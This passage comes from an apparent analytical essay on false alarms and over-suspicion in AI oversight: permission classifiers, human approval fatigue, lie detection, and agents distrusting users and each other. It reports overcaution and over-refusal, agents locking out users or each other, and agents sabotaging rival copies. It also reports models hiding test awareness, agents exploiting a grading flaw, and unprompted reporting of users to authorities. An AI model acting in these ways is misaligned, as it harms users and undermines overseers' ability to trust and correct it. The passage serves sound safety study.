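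Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have cared less about a test environment than about their own code. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own product and published the results while making that product the default. Most importantly, the experiment measured only misses, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

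Anthropic gives two further comparisons, which are weaker:

- Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This sounds careless, but if only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's monitor approves about 99%.
- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode when working on production systems, so the sessions with manual approval may have been riskier to begin with.

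People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the instructions and 5.9% of the actions the task required.

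The conditions were easier than in Anthropic's experiment. Participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unauthorised action. Many of these actions were also mild. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport when they hadn't asked it to, but only about a fifth let it announce their trip publicly.

Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them careful. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions automatically and passed participants the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, no better than the group that saw every prompt. A third group could set rules in advance but mostly chose to be asked each time, and blocked fewer still. The experiment used too few prompts to show much about fatigue.

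Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer's fatigue affects oversight of 125 agent actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after reaching a set capacity. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer checked 64% of all actions. The fatigue is an assumption of the simulation, so the result doesn't prove that people behave this way, but Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline.

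Too many prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Careful human review is therefore often not the realistic alternative to auto mode.

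Users who turn off the prompts can still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to use their judgment when a decision is rare and they can see what depends on it. This makes sense of Anthropic's advice that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers reviewed routine prompts poorly.

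### A test made of hard cases

An independent test of auto mode found far more errors of both kinds. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and missed 81.0% of the harmful ones.

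The gap comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, most of which is easy to judge. Ji and colleagues made every request a borderline case by placing things the user had authorised next to similar things the user had not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with almost the same name. To judge whether the agent picked the right job, the classifier needs to know who owns each one, and that information is often in the command results that Anthropic removes.

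Another reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. These files held the test environment's records of jobs and stored files, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. The unchecked edits therefore explain some of the misses, but not the false alarms.

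On these checked actions, the classifier blocked about 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Moving the threshold can't help a detector like that. In the job-cancellation tasks, auto mode could partly tell harmful actions from harmless ones, blocking 47% of the former and 11% of the latter. It did worst where the agent was restarting services or removing files.

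Auto mode was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not more accurate. In low-risk environments, it blocked 9.2% of harmless actions and 11.9% of harmful ones. In high-risk environments, such as live services, it blocked 34.8% of harmless actions and 25.3% of harmful ones, so the block rate rose more for harmless actions than for harmful ones. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of denying them.

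They don't regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's, and neither set of rates applies to every user. If 1% of a user's harmless actions were as ambiguous as the checked ones in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's traffic, auto mode would wrongly block about 0.7% of all that user's harmless actions. An operator whose agents mostly clean up shared systems should expect rates closer to those in the stress test.

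The test ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, once per request, and another Claude model labelled the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April 2026, for example by letting it check for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. In a later test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, such changes reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish false-alarm rates from before and after the changes, so some of the improvement may have come from a stricter threshold.

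### Checking what a command does

An agent can cause harm with a command that looks ordinary. For example, "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A monitor that reads only the command must treat both cases alike, just as a chatbot must treat an engineer and a criminal alike when they send it the same message.

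Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind for *Shall We Approve?*. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command, but with harmless code behind the command. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier. It blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues tested a stricter reviewer, a language model that read the whole conversation and approved or blocked each command. Harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe versions of those tasks.

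The paper's own system, Caper, gives the reviewer better evidence. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment with no internet access, and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. The reviewer then approves the result or discards it. With this evidence, only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the matching safe tasks.

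Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because a prediction left the effects uncertain. Running the command removed that uncertainty. The median review took about three seconds with or without the report, and running and saving each approved command added only about half a second.

Wu and colleagues designed both the system and these tasks, which suit it well. On a separate set of 682 tasks by another team, the advantage was smaller but still large: 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. A trial run can't reveal effects that appear only later, and neither set of tasks included an attacker trying to fool the system. But for commands whose effects stay on one machine, trial runs are a much better way to reduce errors than any change to the threshold.

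### Errors by setting

A monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on its design. *StepShield* (2026) compares two other monitors, one that matches fixed patterns and one that uses a language model as a judge. The pattern matcher caught 86% of the misbehaving agents but flagged 78% of the harmless cases. The judge caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6% of the harmless cases. The paper reports that 60% of the judge's flags were correct when 8.1% of the cases were harmful. If only 1 case in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

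*AgentGuard* (2026) added a monitor to Claude Code and reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%, but the monitor also refused legitimate work in 19.3% of runs. The share of tasks completed correctly and safely still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, so the added suspicion was worthwhile there. The test tasks contained steps meant to mislead the agent. Few ordinary tasks do, so in ordinary work the harm from refusals at the same rate would probably outweigh the benefit.

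The rows of the table below are not ranked, because the cases differ so much in difficulty. Some miss rates count actions and others count tasks that ended in harm. An operator can use the table to find the cases most like their own and should then measure both rates on their own agents' work.

| Monitor or reviewer | Cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage alone | Anthropic: ordinary work and 52 overeager actions | 8.5% | 6.6% |
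| Auto mode, both stages | The same cases | 0.4% | 17% |
| Auto mode, low-risk environments | Ji and colleagues: deliberately ambiguous requests | 9.2% | 88.1% |
| Auto mode, high-risk environments | The same kinds of request | 34.8% | 74.7% |
| Auto mode with an OpenAI model | Wu and colleagues: harm hidden in ordinary commands | 3.9% | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |
| Reviewer that reads the conversation | The same tasks | 61.8% | 17.6% of tasks ended in harm |
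| Reviewer that also sees the command's effects | The same tasks | 1.0% | 7.8% of tasks ended in harm |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues: requests users had approved, and artificial overeager actions | At most 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Language model judge | *StepShield*: misbehaving and harmless agents | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Pattern matcher | The same cases | 78% | 14% |
| AgentGuard | *AgentGuard*: tasks with misleading steps | 19.3% of runs | 26.7% of runs still abnormal |
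| People approving 18 actions | Yan: everyday tasks in plain language | 5.9% | 40.4% |
| Paid testers approving commands | Anthropic: one dangerous command per session | Not measured | 86.4% |

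## Assistants that distrust their users and their evidence

If a classifier is too suspicious, its operator can quickly raise the threshold. An assistant has no such threshold, so its developer has to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or give it better information. An assistant can also be wrong about more things than a classifier, including the user's motives, today's date, whether the conversation is real and who wrote an instruction.

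### Suspicion of a topic

The most familiar mistake is to infer bad intent from a subject or a word. Anything an innocent user then says in their own defence may count against them, as seemed to happen when students in the cyber-defence competition said they were authorised.

Users can't always tell whether the assistant or a separate classifier refused their request. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5 labelled science questions "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to an older model partway through. Anthropic's classifiers trigger those switches, so retraining the assistant would not have prevented them.

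### Refusing to believe the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model refused to believe him and accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It dismissed one attempt at proof after another, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. It explained that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

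Gemini 2.5, an earlier model, got the year wrong without accusing anybody. In April 2025, a programmer posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum after noticing that the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the programmer's computer. When asked about this, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. Gemini 2.5 attributed the surprising date to an innocent fault, whereas Gemini 3 attributed it to malice, much as players in the dictator game could attribute the same loss to greed or to spite.

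Bayes' rule may explain why repeated proof failed and a search worked. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the year is 2025, and an article dated 2025 is 100 times as likely to turn up if it is. One article raises the probability to about 1%, and three independent articles raise it to about 99%. But if the model suspects that the user forged the first article, it can suspect the same of the other two, so they add almost nothing and the probability stays near 1%. A search result can still raise it because the user doesn't control the source.

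The low starting probability was unreasonable too. Companies usually release a model months after its training data ends, and people go on using it long after that. A model should therefore assign a high probability to the current date being later than the events in its training data, and to some major events being missing from that data.

### Mistaking real work for a test

A model that can't accept the date may conclude that the whole conversation is invented. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how its writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The published summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, but the model still edited it for flow and clarity. The writer was fairly content with the edits. An assistant asked to check the newsletter's facts would have done worse, because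 it would have had little reason to correct errors in a text it took to be fiction.

In much of the published evidence on this kind of suspicion, the model was right. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a test of whether the model would flatter a user's political views. The model replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked the evaluators to be honest about it (Fortune, 2025). The evaluators conceded that the test was somewhat clumsy. Newser's *Creepy Development in AI* reports that the model noticed it was being tested in about 13% of automated tests.

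Even when a model correctly guesses that it is being tested, its suspicion does harm, because the test no longer shows how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to its system card, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to report full results from its scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often said that they looked like tests. Anthropic assumed that the model had also recognised them many times without saying so.

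This persists in newer models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer safeguards) describes significant rates of test awareness, which the models did not always put into words. In September, Anthropic again found unspoken test awareness, this time in Mythos 5.1, by examining the model's internal activity.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. To estimate one, a developer would have to count how often the model mistakes a real user for a tester in ordinary conversations. Counting only the suspicions the model writes down would give too low a rate, because it doesn't write all of them down.

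An assistant can act sensibly without knowing whether it is being tested. Treating a test as real usually wastes a little effort, while treating a real case as a test can lead the assistant to delete somebody's files. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad, then to minimize expected harm, the assistant should treat the situation as real unless the chance that it is a test exceeds 99.9%. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what its actions would do if that conclusion were wrong.

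### Mistaking instructions for an attack

An agent has to ignore some of the instructions it finds in emails and web pages because an attacker may have put them there, but it can also ignore too many. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual. Like a prompt injection, the manual was written by a stranger and tells the agent to run commands. An agent that recognises attacks by their wording may stop, or warn the user about an attack that never happened.

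There is less evidence of this error in assistants than of the other errors. OpenAI saw a similar problem in 2024, when a model it had trained to prioritize developers' instructions over those from users and web pages sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Most measurements come from separate detectors, such as those Liu tested on harmless tool results. An assistant trained on similar examples could learn to make the same mistake, but its error rate could be different.

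Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information rather than as orders. This works fairly well when a user asks an agent to install a program using its manual. The manual's steps are information about how to do what the user asked, so the agent can follow them. A line telling the agent to email the user's passwords to a stranger has nothing to do with installing the program, so the agent has no reason to follow it.

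### Language models as lie detectors

Researchers can measure an assistant's tendency to disbelieve people by giving it statements known to be true or false. For *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine ran 12 such studies with Google's gemini-1.5-flash. Some of the statements came from recordings of students denying that they had cheated in a trivia game. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that in one of the studies, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

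Gemini called about 81% of the honest people liars, but with equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, close to chance. A judge who believed nearly everyone, catching 19.5% of the lies and recognising 85.8% of the truths, would also score 53%. Both judges are equally able to tell lies from truths (d′ of about 0.2). They differ only in their threshold for calling a statement a lie, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

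The average also depends on how many people lie. The next table applies Gemini's two rates to different groups.

| Share of people who lied | Gemini's overall accuracy | Accuracy of believing everybody | Share of Gemini's accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 50% | 52% |
| 10% | 26% | 90% | 11% |
| 1% | 20% | 99% | 1% |

When Markowitz and Levine made lies roughly as rare as they are in everyday life, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%.

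The same model was much more trusting when people talked about their friends. It judged 71.7% of those statements true and was right 57.5% of the time overall. If half of the statements were lies, it recognised about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. The interrogation setting alone seems to have led the model to suspect guilt. Telling the model to answer as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

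Language models do not always lean towards disbelief. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that earlier models judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash are not much better at detecting lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 700 written statements, about half of them lies. Each model worked from one of seven psychological theories of deception. Models using the theory that honest people offer details that can be checked judged 32% of the statements true, while models using the theory that people are honest by default judged 88% true. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across all seven theories.

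The models made half of their judgments with passages retrieved from the theorists' papers and the rest with a short summary of the theory. The passages made no difference to accuracy. According to Markowitz and Levine, a theory gave the models a rule for making judgments when they had no useful evidence. Levine proposed the theory that people are honest by default, but took no part in building the systems or calculating the results.

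### Lost cooperation between agents

An agent that distrusts its colleagues may spend its time checking their work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used a survival game for four agents to measure the losses from such checking. Each agent knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes when somebody volunteers all four answers. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong set of answers kills the agent that volunteered it, but if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

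Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. To separate distrust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 to 5.7, and it finished with an average of 0.86 coins per agent, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1.

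In the versions where the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini Flash's extensive checking protected it from wrong answers but not from indecision. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of its deaths, and wrong answers caused 1%. Chen designed the game to punish delay, and Gemini Flash was one of the two smaller models, so it may have hesitated for reasons other than distrust. A version that limited its checks would help show whether distrust caused the delay.

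The spacing of a teammate's failures also affected suspicion. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the two failures were further apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same share as if it had checked everyone equally. The number of failures was the same in both cases, and the second failure was more recent when they were spread out.

Giving models longer memories can make them cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games of trust and cooperation for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80, and its average reward fell from 8.59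 to 5.19.

The models' written reasoning only partly supports reading this as a grudge. With longer histories, words about cooperation became rarer, but words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, most of the models cooperated much more. Reasoning step by step often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it only had to choose, and 6.9% when it had to write out its reasoning first.

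Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the clearest example of mistaken hostility. Three copies of one model were each told to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

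The first obstruction was an accident caused by conflicting instructions. Once an agent retaliated, the others did have a hostile colleague, so the suspicion was partly self-fulfilling. Some agents worked out what had happened, apologised and called a truce. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

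### Where the suspicion comes from

Developers publish little about their training data, so the causes are partly guesswork, but refusal training is a likely one. In refusal training, developers train a model on many requests, some that it should answer and some that it should refuse. If it should refuse most of the requests that mention explosives, the word alone predicts the right response, and the training does little to teach the model to distinguish a mining engineer from a bomber. Tests that count every refusal as a success reinforce the problem.

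Another probable cause is that developers add many jailbreaks, prompt injections and staged scenarios to the training data, which makes them far more common there than in use. Suppose a test or attack is 20 times as likely as an ordinary case to contain a strange request. If half of the training cases were tests or attacks, 95% of the strange requests in training would come from them. On a service where tests and attacks make up one case in 1,000, only 2% would. An operator can correct a classifier's score for this difference with one multiplication, but an assistant expresses its suspicion in what it writes and does, so the operator has no score to correct.

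A model's training data includes nothing that happened after its cutoff, so later events can surprise it. A model trained mostly on honest mistakes might attribute such a surprise to its own ignorance, while one trained to resist people who tell it strange things about its situation might attribute it to a trick. That could be why Gemini 3 accused Karpathy, but nobody has tested this explanation.

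### Training on harmless look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to train the assistant on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. Shire and Kim's results with a detector suggest the benefit may not extend to prompts from other sources, so a developer should test the retrained assistant on harmless look-alikes that someone else wrote.

Harmless look-alikes also need to be mixed with harmful requests, or the assistant may simply learn to agree to every request. In an experiment that shows this risk, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from one game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in its training. But 98% of the training examples had ended in cooperation, so the model may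 have learned to cooperate with anybody. Only testing it against a player who cheats would show whether it had.

### Judging the answer instead of the person

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5. This training method avoids much of the guessing about users' motives. Earlier training taught a model to answer fully or refuse, depending on whether it classified the request as harmful. Safe-completion training instead grades the answer, penalising those that break the safety rules and rewarding the rest according to how helpful they are. If somebody asks how to ignite a firework, the model can explain the safety rules and how licensed displays work but leave out the wiring, whatever the person intends.

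OpenAI found that this method made models both safer and more helpful, in a controlled experiment and in a comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. Safety improved most for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. These are the company's own tests, but regardless of their results, the method lets the assistant decline a detail without implying that the user is a criminal.

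The method does little to help a user who needs the dangerous detail. An engineer who wants a working exploit to test a patch gets the same general advice as an attacker. The assistant should at least tell the engineer what it has left out.

### Imagining everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution includes written guidance meant to correct an assistant's initial assumptions about users' intentions. In one exercise, the assistant imagines 1,000 people sending the same message, which makes it consider how common bad intentions are before it reacts to a suspicious word. For example, nearly everyone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix wants to avoid an accident, and the few who don't could read the warning on the bottle. The constitution also classes some habits as over-cautious, such as lecturing people who didn't ask for advice and refusing to discuss hypothetical cases.

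There is good evidence that written guidance changes how suspicious a model is, but much less evidence that it makes the model more discerning. The theories of deception changed how often models believed a statement far more than how often they were right, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts had a similar effect. Lowering suspicion may be enough for an assistant whose only fault is that it starts out too suspicious. The developer still needs to measure both wrongful suspicion and misplaced trust afterwards, since the same guidance could make an already trusting model too trusting.

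### Checking before disbelieving

Gemini 3 needed a web search more than it needed a kinder view of human nature. An assistant that can look something up has a third option besides believing and disbelieving. If q is the chance that a claim is false, and a check would settle the matter, checking is worthwhile when

cost of the check < the smaller of q × cost of believing a false claim and (1 − q) × cost of rejecting a true one

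Suppose a user says that a software package was withdrawn last week because of a security flaw. The assistant has no record of this and puts the chance that it is false at 20%. Believing a false warning would waste $10 of work, and rejecting a true one would do $100 of damage. The expected loss is therefore $2 if the assistant believes the user and $80 if it doesn't, so a search that costs a few cents is well worth it. But if only one user in 1,000 would lie, and a lie would cost $1, even a one-cent check costs more than it saves. Gemini Flash made the mistake of checking when it wasn't worthwhile, because it kept paying to check a teammate that was always right.

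Developers can make some checks unnecessary by putting the current date in the system prompt. A search can confirm other claims, such as that a flaw exists, but not a user's reason for asking about it. In Anthropic's access programmes for vetted organisations, people check the user's identity once, so the assistant doesn't have to guess it in every conversation.

### Does charity invite deception?

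The worry that liars will take advantage of charitable assistants is justified. Anybody can claim to be a nurse or a security engineer, and the guidance is public. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify more often than Mythos 5 did, and cooperated with more misuse.

But disbelief only protects anyone if an assistant disbelieves liars more often than honest people. In the cheating interviews, Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 86% of the lies but also disbelieved 81% of the truths. Accusing 81% of the students at random would have caught 81% of the liars, just five percentage points fewer.

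Believing a user is also a separate decision from giving that user something dangerous. Somebody who falsely claims to have a burn and asks how to treat it gains nothing by lying. Lying also gains nothing when the task is among the most dangerous, because the constitution has Claude refuse to help whatever the user says. Lies are useful for requests between these extremes, such as the one for the web server exploit. The constitution argues that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows, which is a fair way to assign blame but doesn't help the victims. For these in-between requests, a safer answer or proof of identity is a better defence than the assistant's opinion of the user's honesty.

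Two more of Anthropic's experiments show why making agents more suspicious in general is a poor answer to deception. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options when their shared evidence pointed to the wrong one, so they could succeed only by believing a member who knew something the others didn't. Anthropic points out that more scepticism would help with the first task and hurt with the second.

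Mythos 5 nevertheless did best at both. It chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the bad scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Its groups chose the better option in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. It seems to have been better at working out whom to believe, which it could not have achieved just by being more or less suspicious overall. However, the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one eventually contradicted the others. An assistant that hears a single unverifiable story from one user has no other reports to compare it with.

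## What to do after an alarm, and how to learn from it

If a detector estimates a 5% chance of harm, its operator may have good reason to block one answer but not to close somebody's account. Most operators can respond to an alarm in more than one way, and each response needs its own threshold, because asking an innocent person a question does far less harm than reporting them to the police.

### One detector, several thresholds

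The table lists seven responses, roughly in order of how much they harm an innocent person.

| Response | What an innocent person loses | What it does about a harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Some privacy | Nothing yet, but it may help to reveal a pattern |
| Ask for a reason or confirmation | A few seconds | Produces new evidence, if liars find the question harder to answer |
| Warn | Some goodwill | Deters people who were hesitating |
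| Give a limited answer | Whatever the answer leaves out | Withholds the dangerous part |
| Block the request | The answer, and any work that depended on it | Stops this attempt |
| Suspend the account | All use of the service | Stops later attempts, until the person opens another account |
| Report to an authority | Possibly a job, a reputation or their liberty | May stop the person everywhere |

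The order depends partly on the circumstances. A limited answer, such as one from an older model, can do more harm than a block if the user doesn't know that anything is missing. For an agent working overnight, a block that lets it try another route may be less disruptive than a question nobody will answer until morning. Attackers can also learn from a warning which message triggered the alarm, so an operator may prefer to log a doubtful case silently and wait for more evidence.

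The probability rule works for a series of responses if the operator counts only what each one adds to the milder one before it. The operator should move to the stronger response when

q > extra cost to an innocent person / (extra cost to an innocent person + extra harm prevented)

where q is again the probability of harm. Suppose blocking a request costs an innocent user $10 and prevents an average of $1,000 of harm if the request is harmful. The operator should block when q is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. Suppose that suspending the account as well costs an innocent user another $2,000 and prevents another $3,000 of harm from later requests. The threshold for suspension is then 2,000/5,000, or 40%. Between 1% and 40%, the operator should block the request but leave the account open.

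Comparing suspension with doing nothing would give a threshold of 33%. That is too low because the estimated benefit of suspension would include preventing harm that the block would have prevented anyway.

If an operator applied both thresholds to a million requests, each from a different account and 100 of them harmful, a detector with a d′ of 3 would block about 1,200 harmless requests and 49 harmful ones. It would suspend about five innocent users and eight harmful ones. Suspending everyone it blocked would catch 41 more harmful users and prevent another $123,000 of harm, but it would also suspend about 1,200 more innocent people, costing them $2.4 million.

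The high threshold for suspension is hard to test. To show that the detector wrongly suspends fewer than five users in a million, the operator would have to run it on about 600,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. It is safer to require several independent signs, or to have a person read each case before suspending anyone. A person can easily read 13 cases carefully, but reading all 1,250 blocked requests at five minutes each would take about 100 hours.

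### Refusals that harm the user

An agent with access to a company's systems can not only decline a task but also act against the person who assigned it. hadad's *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a destructive refusal. One example is an agent that writes notes into shared memory files to stop other copies of itself from finishing the work. In another example, AI agents locked a startup's cofounder out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours.

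The post doesn't say what triggered those agents. In Anthropic's translation experiment, copies of a model locked each other out because of conflicting instructions, though no user had done anything wrong. So the startup's case is better evidence of how much damage a lockout can do than of what causes one.

hadad accepts that AI systems must sometimes refuse, and wants them to stop and tell the user that they have stopped. Banning an account or notifying the authorities should be the provider's decision, not the agent's. The most persuasive reason is that attackers can trigger a punishment on purpose. If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, anyone who wants to disrupt a company can plant a file or send an email that makes an employee look guilty.

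Attackers can make even strong evidence unreliable by framing innocent users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is doing something terrible, half of those users leave clear evidence of it, and attackers frame one innocent user in 10,000. Two thirds of the users with clear evidence against them have then been framed. A better detector wouldn't help, because the planted evidence is identical to the real thing. But if the agent only stops work, framing somebody achieves much less, and fewer attackers will bother.

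Attackers can also exploit rerouting. If a web page contains both a prompt injection and text about hacking, the hacking text may trigger a classifier that reroutes the task to an older model, which may be easier to fool. When the alarm came from something the agent read, an operator could avoid this by removing the suspicious page or pausing the agent.

Lockouts are also hard to undo. In the post's hypothetical example, a false alarm during routine maintenance leads an agent to lock a hospital's medical records while doctors are performing procedures. The staff could explain that the activity was maintenance, but developers train models to hold firm when a user argues with a refusal, because jailbreakers argue too. The lockout could then continue no matter what evidence the staff offered, and patients could be harmed.

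Two of the post's other arguments are less certain. One is that a model trained to sabotage users it disapproves of may learn that harming people is acceptable in general. This is a reasonable worry, but the post has no experiment to support it. The other is that destructive refusals hardly affect real criminals, who can run their agents in isolated virtual machines. Skilled criminals could do this, but careless ones might not, and an agent could occasionally stop one by locking them out. The provider could usually do the same by having a person check the account before suspending it.

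Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave a company with two incomplete copies. An agent that refuses to continue should finish or reverse the current step, tell the user what remains undone, and leave them in control.

### Should an AI report its user?

Reporting someone to the authorities can do the most harm to an innocent person, and some models have done it in tests without being asked. Willison quotes a passage on "high-agency behavior" from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It describes scenarios in which users committed egregious wrongdoing and the model had access to a command line. If the system prompt also told it something like "take initiative", the model would frequently take drastic action, such as locking users out or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

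Anthropic advised caution with instructions like "take initiative" in ethically questionable contexts. A developer might write this to get a more diligent coding assistant and unknowingly lower the model's threshold for reporting people. Test scenarios in which someone has done wrong also can't show how often a model would report an innocent person.

There are serious reasons to let AI systems report what they see. An agent may be the only witness to wrongdoing, and if it only refuses to help, the wrongdoer can carry on with another tool. Agents can also notice misconduct by other agents sooner than people do. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour, when they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the software that graded their answers. A method for exploiting the flaw spread through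 a shared library over the next 27 minutes, and some agents adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents later challenged the cheating without outside intervention.

A report like that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages but hadn't understood why they mattered.

Both cases support reporting to the people who run the system, who can check the facts and restore anything they stopped by mistake. Reports to outsiders are much riskier, mainly because serious crimes are rare. Suppose 10 million sessions include 100 serious crimes, and an agent reports 90% of the crimes but also 0.1% of the innocent sessions. The police would receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Each false report could expose private documents and start an investigation, and officers would soon learn to ignore the reports. An agent also sees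 only part of what a company does, and may mistake a training exercise for a crime or a forged document for a genuine one.

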